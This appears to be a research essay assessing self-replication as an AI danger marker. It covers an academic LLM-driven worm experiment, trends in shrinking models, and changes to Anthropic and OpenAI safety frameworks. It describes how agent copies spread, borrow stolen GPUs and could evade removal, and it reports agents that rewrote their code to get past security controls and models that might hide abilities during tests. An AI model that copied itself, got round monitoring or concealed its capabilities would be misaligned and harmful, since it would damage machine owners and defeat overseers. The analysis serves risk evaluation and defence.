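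People ended or slowed these outbreaks by reducing one of these factors. Patches reduce the share of suitable targets, and cleaning reduces the days before removal. Registering WannaCry's web address stopped attempts to spread from infected machines that could reach it. The Conficker group's work on web addresses stopped the worm's author from sending orders to infected machines but removed no copies, which helps explain why so many remained.

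A worm can spread even when only a tiny share of targets are suitable, if each attempt takes few resources. Witty, released in March 2004, could infect only machines running one company's security products. Only about 1 in 360,000 internet addresses belonged to one of its victims, yet it infected 12,000 of them in half an hour. Slammer, released in January 2003, infected most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes, so it doubled about every 40 seconds on average. The program was 376 bytes long, and an infected machine could send out thousands of copies a second without checking what was at the receiving addresses.

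An AI agent can't work like this, because it has to run a large model many times to attack a single machine. But it can attack machines that differ from one another.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm to test how much that advantage would help it. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, without retraining it. Earlier evaluations had mostly judged such models too weak for serious attacks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for instance, had put all 17 models it assessed in its green zone for cyberattacks. The Toronto group thought small models mainly lacked knowledge, not the ability to make decisions, so they wrote a harness that supplied relevant information at each stage.

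The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated smart devices. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm identified the weakness in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper's figure of 73.8% of the network exploited is 23.1 divided by 31.3. The share of all 33 machines is 70%.) The copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven.

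Most attempts failed. Of 954 attempts across all the runs, 785 identified the right weakness, 346 of those gained full control, and 306 of those produced a working copy, a success rate of 32%. When an attempt found the weakness but still failed, the cause was usually faulty attack code. The worm still spread because other copies attacked the same machines again, and nothing stopped them.

The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The agents gained full control of these in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the harness looked up for them. This suggests that a worm of this kind could exploit new flaws without retraining.

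These results have large limits, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The tests therefore don't measure how well the worm would find scattered targets or survive attempts to remove it.

To save hardware, the researchers answered all the copies' requests from a shared pool of 30 of their own GPUs, which stood in for captured ones, so the worm did not run on the machines it captured. The 306 copies were copies of the harness, and the weights never moved, so they would not count as self-replication under Pan and colleagues' rule. All requests also passed back through the first machine, so switching it off would probably have stopped every copy, although the paper describes the design as having no single point of failure.

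The group tested the missing step separately on the five machines meant to have GPUs. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, agents given login details installed the model and started a copy that used it. The success rate was 93.8% when the copy could rely on the shared pool instead. The copies in Palisade's three-hop chain ran on GPUs they had captured, but the researchers had chosen every target. No published test has yet involved a worm that both finds its own targets and runs its model on the machines it captures.

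### Borrowed and stolen computing power

In the Toronto design, a copy of the worm on a machine without a GPU sends its model requests to a copy on a machine with one. This weakens the objection that few machines have suitable accelerators, since an office printer can launch attacks if a GPU elsewhere runs the model. It also weakens the objection about file size, because only the machines with GPUs need the weights. The GPUs available to the worm still limit what it can do.

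An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Each Toronto run had the equivalent of two GPUs and made about nine attempts a day, or 4.5 per GPU. Take that rate and the 32% success rate, and suppose that a captured GPU lasts ten days and that one target in five is reachable and vulnerable (both invented figures). If every vulnerable machine could run the model, the reproduction number would be

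4.5 × 0.2 × 0.32 × 10 ≈ 2.9

and the worm would spread. Now suppose that only one in 50 of those vulnerable machines has a suitable GPU. The share of suitable targets falls from 20% to 0.4%, and the reproduction number falls to about 0.06. If each of those machines had eight GPUs, as many AI servers do, it would still be only about 0.46.

Even with borrowing, the worm in this example would die out. Each GPU would power the capture of about three machines before its owner recovered it, but would bring in only 0.06 new GPUs. Someone who started with 100 GPUs would infect about 300 machines before the attacks stopped. Borrowing lets a worm do more harm with the GPUs it has, and to many more kinds of machine, but the worm population sustains itself only if it replaces GPUs as fast as it loses them.

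At the Toronto worm's speed, this would require about one attempt in 14 to target a vulnerable machine with a GPU. In the test network the share was roughly one in seven. On the open internet it would be far lower for a worm that picked targets at random, but an agent could raise it by being selective, for example by going after software developers who already have access to the right hardware, as Ladish suggests. Capturing ordinary machines can help too, because a printer may be able to reach a GPU server that is inaccessible from outside the company. The hardware objection therefore depends partly on how easily an agent can locate GPUs before it spends hours on an attack.

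The growth in the tests fits this account. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, as expected when captured machines add no computing power. Exponential growth would require the worm to gain GPUs as it spread.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough to run their model. This estimate is rough, because dividing the revenue they cite by the prices they cite gives 12 to 19 million, and some of that revenue came from other equipment. At eight GPUs per server, 15 to 20 million GPUs would fill only about two million servers, many of them in data centres with professional security staff.

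The Toronto group says that the attacker's marginal cost for each new infection is zero, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. They argue that this changes the economics of hacking. Until now, an attacker could pay experts to tailor an attack to one target, or release a worm that hit many machines but only those with particular flaws. An AI worm could spread to many machines and tailor its attack to each one.

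This is right about money, but a stolen GPU can still power only a few attacks a day, and the owner may notice the theft during the hours spent on a target that is hard to break into. A copy probably also lasts less time on stolen hardware.

Criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and such campaigns have used at least two of the weaknesses in the Toronto network. So thieves can evidently keep stolen machines long enough to profit from them. But mining is easier than running a large language model. A mining program can run on an ordinary processor, slow down to avoid attention, and earn a little even on a weak machine, where a large language model would be close to useless.

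Captured machines often hold keys that let software use commercial AI services, and a worm might also steal these. It could then use a much stronger model without capturing a GPU, but it would depend on an AI company, which could cancel the keys. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using any such keys.

### Where the comparison with worms breaks down

The four factors look very different for the two kinds of worm:

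| Factor | Traditional worm | Worm run by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | Hundreds of millions per machine, for Slammer | About 4.5 per GPU in the Toronto tests |
| Suitable targets | Machines with the flaws its author chose | Machines with any weakness the model can exploit, if the worm also holds enough GPUs |
| Success rate | High on matching machines, zero on others | 32% on a varied set of vulnerable machines |
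| Days before removal | Years, for many Conficker infections | Not measured |

The history of worms may be most misleading about patches, because defenders could not end an outbreak with a single fix if an AI agent could exploit many flaws. Suppose a worm depends on one flaw, which is present on 5% of machines. Once everyone has installed the patch, the worm has nothing left to attack. But an agent that can exploit ten such flaws, each on a random 5% of machines, can get into 40% of all machines (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and patching one flaw everywhere lowers this only to 37%.

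Defenders could still prevent much of an outbreak through ordinary maintenance, because the Toronto worm used only known kinds of weakness, such as unpatched software and default passwords. But people have neglected this work since the first worms. GAO found in 1989 that some sites had not installed fixes they already had, and the victims of WannaCry and NotPetya had not installed a patch that had been available for months.

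The Toronto agents also rewrote their own code a few times, to get past security controls or after a failed attempt, though nobody had told them to improve it. Segerie's argument about selection depends on copies altering themselves, and these edits are modest evidence that they can. The paper does not show that any of the changes made later copies better at spreading.

Defenders have the advantage of speed for now. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. Slammer, by contrast, infected most of its victims before anyone could respond. Experts took two days to clear the Morris worm from most sites, which would be a reasonable response time against something as slow as the Toronto worm, at least if defenders noticed it promptly. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and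 models become more efficient.

An AI worm is also harder to spread because its file is so large. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model is about 36 million times the size of Slammer. No machine could send a file that large to random addresses across the internet. The agent has to break in first and then transfer the model, which gives defenders a second chance to catch it.

Defenders would find it hard to repeat their partial success against Conficker. Its copies needed orders from outside, which the working group tried to block. A copy that carries its own model and prompt can act without them. But a copy that borrows a model depends on its connection to a GPU, much as Conficker depended on its web addresses, and defenders who found the GPU machines could cut off many copies at once. The harness would remain on the ordinary machines, using little space or power. It might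 stay there for years, as Conficker did, and start working again if someone connected it to another model.

The biggest unknown is how long any of these copies would last. The Toronto worm left consistent traces, including unusual network connections and the same stolen passwords appearing on many machines. The researchers deliberately left out concealment, so a criminal's version would probably be harder to spot, but it would also face defences that the test network lacked.

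Security officers interviewed for TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* took the result seriously but saw no reason to panic. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet said that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make it harder for a worm to spread through real networks. He is probably right about the security tools. The other two are less reassuring, because the Toronto group designed its worm to cope with varied machines, and old systems tend to have more known flaws.

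Horwitz thought attackers were more likely, in the near term, to use AI for separate parts of an attack than to release a fully autonomous worm. Something close to this has already happened. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points. The attackers got most of the benefit of automation without needing the model to copy itself.

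## Which objections weaken as models shrink and hardware spreads

Several practical objections depend on how much memory a model needs and how many computers have that much, and both are changing quickly. The Toronto worm ran on a 2025 model that needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory, which few computers have. By April 2026 anyone could download Qwen3.6-27B, the model that later copied itself across Palisade's rented servers. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 15 GB and fits on a high-end gaming card.

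### How fast small models catch up

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming GPU trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. The GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

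Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For example, in Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from a year earlier. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52%, far below o1-mini's 74% and close to the 50% that Claude 2.1 scored in 2023.

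Open-weight models are closer to the leaders when their size isn't limited. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

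Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first leading model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the tests changed each time. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

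These estimates differ on whether the gap is narrowing, but all put it at roughly a year or less. Claude Opus 4.6, which produced working copies in 81% of its Palisade runs, came out in February 2026. If the same lags applied to replication, a model on one gaming GPU would match it between August 2026 and February 2027. The lags may not apply, since most of the small-model figures come from exam questions rather than long tasks on a computer.

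### How a model gets smaller

Several developments let people run a given level of ability on less hardware, but only some of them shrink the file.

| Development | File size | Fast memory needed | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per parameter (quantisation) | Smaller | Less | Lower |
| Better training, including distillation | Smaller for the same ability | Less | Lower |
| Using only part of the weights for each token | No smaller | Little or no less | Much lower |
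| Faster chips and better software for serving many users | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Lower |

Quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 makes its file four times smaller, but leaves little room for further reduction. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a user's article on Hugging Face, describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its 284 billion parameters at about 2 bits and the more sensitive ones at 8. It takes up 80.8 GB, compared with 568 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits typically lowers a model's score by one to three points on the index the article uses, and the 2-bit version loses slightly more.

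Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one, which makes the small model more capable without increasing its file size. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 scored 62%. However, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Densing Law of LLMs* that distilled models usually had less ability per parameter than the models they came from. Both findings can be true, because a distilled model may be worse for its size than its teacher and still better than other small models.

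Mixture-of-experts designs mainly make models faster. According to the Hugging Face article, gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it can produce 40 to 60 tokens a second on a laptop, compared with 8 to 12 for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. This makes slower machines usable, but copying the model still requires transferring and storing the whole file.

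Cheaper inference doesn't reduce the size of a model's weights file or the memory needed to run it. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A copy that buys access to a hosted model gets the full saving, but one that runs alone on its own weights misses any part of it that comes from serving many customers at once.

Xiao and colleagues estimated how fast models shrink overall. They calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to match each of 29 open-weight models, and divided that number by the model's actual size. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. If this continues, the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability after *t* months is

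*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 2^(−*t*/3.3)

which is a twelvefold reduction in a year. The estimate rests on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, none of which requires an agent to work for hours.

Knowledge of obscure facts doesn't seem to shrink in this way. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor institution. If facts were becoming more compact at the rate Xiao and colleagues found, scores at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by about 0.1 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses at a time.

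A model can't shrink indefinitely without forgetting things. This limits a small copy that needs rare knowledge and can't look it up. It is less of a barrier to replication, because an agent on the internet can search for the details of a security flaw, and the Toronto harness supplied such details automatically.

The objection about file size is weakening quickly. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies more often than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters.

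### Which machines could run a copy

A machine that can store a model may still lack the memory to run it. Epoch AI calculates that a gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run a model of about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and a 32 GB card about 40 billion. That assumes the model works with about 8,000 tokens of text at a time. An agent reading long command outputs could easily need 20,000 tokens, which would lower the limits to about 11 billion parameters on the smaller card and 25 billion on the larger one, based on Epoch AI's figures. Compressing this working text would free some of the memory.

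Most gaming computers have less memory than either card. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs are the* (2026) reports that 25.90% of users surveyed by Steam, a games platform, in July 2026 had 16 GB of graphics memory, and that most had 12 GB or less. Fewer than a quarter, and probably far fewer, therefore had more than 16 GB. By Epoch AI's method, a 16 GB card can run a model of about 12 billion parameters.

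Hardware is improving, though the figures are unreliable. According to Khan's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Shows A Spike In 16 GB System RAM*, 21.53% of users had 16 GB in March, which is a rise of more than four percentage points in four months. Part of that rise may come from better counting. PC Gamer (2026) reports that Valve, Steam's owner, fixed an error that misreported the memory of some cards, and TweakTown notes that the survey now records AMD's Radeon cards more accurately. TechRadar expects graphics cards to become more expensive, which would slow upgrades.

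Smaller models increase the number of usable machines more than new hardware does. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, the parameters needed for a given level of ability would fall from 27 billion to 12 billion in about four months. A model that size would fit on the 16 GB cards that a quarter of Steam users already own. The laptop article shows the same effect over two years. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The improvement is real, but the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months means little, because points on an index don't measure an amount of intelligence.

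It is harder to predict when a gaming card could run a model that can replicate. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete Anthropic's whole test sequence, has 744 billion parameters. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model of similar ability will fit on a 32 GB card by late 2027. Osman runs a company that helps people use AI on their own hardware, but the forecast is slightly more cautious than the trend in the 2024 study. On that trend, reducing 744 billion parameters to 40 billion would take a little over four halvings, or about 14 months from GLM-5.2's release in mid-2026.

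Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach this level sooner, by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's lag implies roughly the same date. GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, and a model that runs on one gaming card should match that 6 to 12 months later. The forecasts differ by about a year. Epoch AI suspects that small models do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the earlier date more likely to be wrong.

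Even a computer with enough memory may be a poor host. Many gaming PCs are off for much of the day, and most are behind home routers that block incoming connections. The objection that too few machines are suitable is getting weaker, but more slowly than it would seem from memory figures alone.

### Absolute and relative ability

A copy that can run on a gaming card in 2027 will compete with whatever the leading companies have built by then. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. The performance effect gives everyone more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Their analysis covers the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model.

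Some harms, such as making a known pathogen, depend on what a copy can do in absolute terms. Pilz and colleagues think better models may not be enough for defence in biotechnology, because the field may greatly favour attackers. A former OpenAI researcher, writing in Lawfare, asks what will happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" is widely available.

Other harms depend on relative ability. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples of competition in which the best model may win most of the rewards, even if its lead is small. A copy selling lawful services may therefore earn little if a competitor has a slightly better model. A copy trying to break into an AI company is also at a disadvantage, because the company can use its latest models to find weaknesses first.

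A bank updates its software and can buy better defences, so it becomes harder to hack over time. A cheap television box that no longer gets updates stays as easy to hack as it was, or becomes easier as people publish its flaws. Leading models do little to protect such a device unless someone uses them to fix or disconnect it. As small models improve, they are therefore likely to be able to hack neglected machines well before defended ones.

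Making a copy also depends more on a model's absolute ability than on how it compares with other models. Pilz and colleagues point out that laggards catch up when performance has a ceiling, since the leaders can't improve much further. Installing a model on a server has a ceiling, because an agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time. Ordinary office work may be similar. The investor Tunguz, citing the paper *Intelligence per Watt*, writes that the best local model matched or beat a leading model 23.2% of the time in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025.

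One objection is that a model that needs scattered copies is too weak to matter. As models shrink and hardware spreads, this objection weakens for tasks of fixed difficulty, because copies running in 2027 may be about as capable as the leading models of 2026. It remains fairly strong for contests with well-defended opponents.

The delay before small models catch up with the leading ones also gives people time to prepare. Helen Toner calls this an adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

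Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that using these buffers well is more realistic than trying to stop abilities from spreading. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute puts the gap between leading and public models at a few months at most, and concludes that building resilience is urgent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. Epoch AI's figures imply a buffer of about four to six months before an open-weight model has a newly demonstrated replication skill, and up to a year before a model with that skill runs on a gaming card.

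### Rent, payment and detection

A smaller model can run on a cheaper accelerator, so renting hardware for a copy of a given ability costs less. Under the earlier growth formula, this helps a copy funded by fraud or a sponsor much more than one funded by selling lawful services.

However small models get, a cloud company can still close an account, so payment controls still work on rented machines. They don't work on stolen or privately owned machines, and smaller models can run on more of these. Someone with a suitable gaming card can host a copy at home for the price of electricity, with no identity check. Osman says that eight older gaming cards that once held a single Llama 2 70B can now run about 15 agents on Qwen3.5-27B. He doesn't give the settings, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a few human accomplices could keep many more copies running than before.

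Detection could become easier or harder. A 15 GB download, smaller than many video games, attracts less attention than one of 119 GB. A model that fills a 24 GB graphics card will probably annoy an owner who tries to play a game, but one that needs 4 GB might go unnoticed. As more people run AI on their own computers, a busy graphics card will also look less suspicious.

But defenders can use cheap models too. A company could have a small model read the logs of every machine it owns, which would once have cost too much. Such monitoring would mostly protect organisations that already take security seriously, so copies might last longer in homes than in companies. If smaller models tripled the share of suitable targets while better monitoring cut a copy's average life to a third, the reproduction number would stay the same.

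### What hardware does not change

Two objections would hold even if every television could run a leading model. The first is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without copying itself, and the second is that copying alone does no great harm.

Better small models would make an outbreak easier, but they may also strengthen the case against using replication as a marker, because more harmless systems would pass the test. In the earlier example, 95% of dangerous systems and 34% of harmless ones could replicate, so a pass raised the probability of danger from 1% to about 2.7%. If small models improve until 80% of harmless systems can replicate, a pass would raise it only to about 1.2%.

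| Objection | What it rests on | Direction of the trend | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are too large to move unnoticed | The file size of a model able to replicate | Weakening fast | A model of a few gigabytes that completes every step on real machines |
| Too few machines can run a copy | The memory a model needs and the memory ordinary computers have | Weakening, mainly because models shrink | Sustained spread between ordinary home computers |
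| Copies cannot pay for computing power | Income compared with rent | Weakening for crime and sponsored copies, changing little for lawful work | An agent that covers its costs for months without help |
| Cloud and payment firms can cut copies off | Copies having to rent machines | Holding for rented machines, weakening for stolen or owned ones | A lasting population that rents nothing |
| Defenders would find and remove the copies | How long a copy survives | Unclear | Evidence that copies last long enough to replace themselves |
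| A model that needs scattered copies is too weak to matter | Its ability compared with the task or with its opponents | Weakening for tasks of fixed difficulty, holding for contests | Copies of a downloadable model that defeat well-equipped defenders |
| Catastrophe does not require copying | The existence of other routes to great harm | Does not depend on hardware | A showing that every serious route passes through copying |
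| Copying alone does no great harm | What copies do after they spread | Does not depend on hardware | A showing that a surviving population would become very harmful |

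## What could serve as a better marker

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given self-replication less weight as a marker in their safety frameworks. Their reasons only partly overlap with the sceptics', and neither framework replaces the old replication test with a stricter one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed the marker's role

Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of two triggers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger rules on security and release. The other trigger was a large increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training. The replication test consisted of tasks that would each take a competent specialist two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold by passing half the tasks.

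A model could cross Anthropic's replication threshold without replicating anything, because only one of the five tasks Anthropic gave as placeholders involved spreading. In that task, the model had to write a worm and get it onto machines with passwords such as "password". The worm's copies called Claude over the internet, so they did not carry its weights. The other four tasks were to steal access keys with a fake version of Anthropic's service, plant a hidden behaviour in an open-weight model, exploit a database flaw, and add a feature to some web software.

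Anthropic made the test easy on purpose, to get a warning well before the danger. It wanted a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without better methods). It thought a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to steal its own weights past even simple security. For the next level, ASL-4, Anthropic sketched a model much closer to self-sustaining replication, which could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although a focused human effort could still stop it.

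In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help (Anthropic, 2024). Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but not automatically to ASL-3. According to the change log in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and made the change because it now believed that replication skills at the original level did not call for ASL-3.

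Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns the automation of research. None covers replication, and Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving it out. It gives only the general reasons that a company which pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid.

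OpenAI did something similar. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked risk categories including model autonomy. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category up. Self-improvement stayed tracked, while autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category. OpenAI studies this category, but as Air and colleagues point out, it no longer delays a release.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the research categories could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet these criteria. The framework adds that the threat models for replication (accounts of how the harm would come about) are not mature enough.

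OpenAI's definition also covers little. A model qualifies only if its illegal activities add up to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also do this without using abilities from the tracked categories, such as hacking. The Palisade agents broke into their targets, so they would fall mainly under cybersecurity. A model that met the definition could already cause a catastrophe, so replication defined this way is nearly useless as an early warning.

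### The objection that the bar moved as models approached it

Critics object that the companies demoted the marker while measured ability was rising, as both the UK institute's tests and Palisade's show. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced a working copy in 16% of its Palisade runs. Opus 4.6 reached 81%. It came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic's new policy took effect.

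A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* calls the 2024 change unsettling, complains that Anthropic did not explain it, and asks why the company needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of OpenAI's changes, argues that replication can matter even when no one can name the harm it would lead to. It calls it hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail".

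The timing is weak evidence of bad faith. Palisade published its results only in May 2026, after both companies had made their changes, and a sceptic would expect the marker to become less useful as more models passed. Anthropic also explained the 2024 change, though in two sentences and without evidence.

A better argument for the critics is that a company can raise a threshold it decides was too low. Anthropic already had a higher one in its 2023 sketch of ASL-4, and OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists, among its examples for the highest level of loss-of-control risk, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But the company calls most of these levels exploratory.

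### Five candidates compared

A good marker appears before the harm, is much more common among dangerous systems than harmless ones (a high likelihood ratio), and is something evaluators can measure. No candidate does well on all three.

| Candidate | Does it come before the harm? | Does it separate dangerous from harmless systems? | Can evaluators measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival against active defenders | Perhaps only just | Fairly well | With difficulty |
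| Income above running cost | Probably | Poorly | Fairly easily |
| Unprompted copying | Not reliably | Well, if the system copies itself against instructions | Results vary with the situation |
| Offensive cyber ability | Usually | Moderately | Fairly well |
| Automation of AI research | Probably | Poorly on its own | Badly so far |

Of these abilities, survival against defenders comes closest to supporting the argument for a marker, since it concerns whether people could get rid of the copies. Far fewer harmless models would have this ability than can install software on a server. But copies that survive may still do very little, as happened with Conficker.

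Income is easier to measure because the test only compares an agent's earnings with its running costs. But businesses want agents that earn more than they cost, so many harmless systems will pass. A fail isn't very reassuring either, because a copy on stolen hardware can run without paying for it.

Unprompted copying is the only candidate marker that measures a model's inclination to copy itself. Few people would call a model harmless if it copied itself after its operators had told it not to. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model can behave very differently when its situation changes, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more advanced model might recognise a test and conceal what it can do. This marker also misses deliberate release, because the intent to copy the model then comes from a person.

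Automation of AI research might give the earliest warning, since Anthropic expects that it could make every other threat develop very quickly, but it is hard to measure. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It revised this in April and again in July, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition would not be met if automation doubled the pace of progress while other factors halved it.

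One of OpenAI's two indicators for fully automated AI research has a different problem, which is that it takes months to confirm. It requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, so about three generations would appear in three months, before anyone could be sure that the indicator had been met.

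Offensive cyber ability looks like the best single marker at present. An AI needs it to copy itself onto stolen machines, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed it even though they did not copy themselves. The marker therefore covers some routes to harm that a replication test misses. OpenAI's "High" level of cyber ability includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

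OpenAI also uses this marker for the risk that a model escapes control, because a model that is good at hacking might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. The marker has had practical effects too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its work on monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level.

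The main weakness of a cyber marker is that defenders need the same skills. Anthropic declined to set a cyber threshold in 2024 partly because defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.0 covers cyber capabilities. If every good programming model eventually becomes good at hacking, a cyber test will distinguish between systems no better than today's replication tests do. It would also miss a model that could help make a pathogen but was bad at hacking.

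### What a stricter replication test would require

Evaluators could improve the replication test by taking away the help experimenters have supplied so far. They might release an agent on one machine in a closed network of a thousand, without telling it which others were vulnerable. A few dozen machines would have suitable accelerators, which their simulated owners would already be using. Security staff wouldn't know when the release would happen. They would monitor the network with ordinary tools and remove any copy they found. Once a copy was running elsewhere, the evaluators would switch off the first machine, as Anthropic planned in its 2023 worm task.

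The test would have to last weeks. A typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder, so a three-day test would end before most owners noticed anything. Four weeks would leave time for several rounds of detection, removal and further copying.

A pass should mean a reproduction number above one, so that each copy makes more than one successor on average. This is harder to establish than a single successful copy, because chance matters more when there are few copies. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, a population that starts from one copy still dies out about 42% of the time. One failed release would therefore prove little, but five independent releases would all fail only about 1.3% of the time.

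Measuring the reproduction number precisely takes more copies. With 100 copies, the margin of error around a value of 1 is about ±0.2, so evaluators could only just distinguish 1.2 from 1. They would need to spread these copies over several runs and replace captured machines, because otherwise the population might shrink only because it had run out of targets.

The computing would be fairly cheap. At $1.35 an hour for an A100, running 100 copies of Qwen3.6-27B for ten days each would cost about $32,000. Paying security staff for several weeks would probably cost more. Making the test realistic would be much harder, because a closed network has no real cloud companies, banks or careless strangers. Evaluators would have to simulate them and might make them too easy or too hard to fool. Testing on the open internet would avoid this problem but could start the outbreak that the test is meant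 to warn about.

### Whether a strict test would come too late

Defenders of the existing marker can reply that by the time a model can pass such a test, it can already do what people fear. Anthropic made its 2023 tasks easy for this reason, so sceptics who complain that harmless models pass them are objecting to a deliberate choice.

The speed of recent progress strengthens this reply. Claude Opus went from 16% to 81% in three months. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed its models in full after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. On a six-month schedule, evaluators could see models clearly fail one assessment and easily pass the next, with no intermediate result to warn them.

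Even if a test gives late warning about one model, it can still give early warning about others. If a closed model passes the test before its release, its developer can restrict it, and governments and security teams can prepare in the months before an open-weight model catches up. This depends on the developer running the test and publishing the result, and it would not work if an open-weight model passed first.

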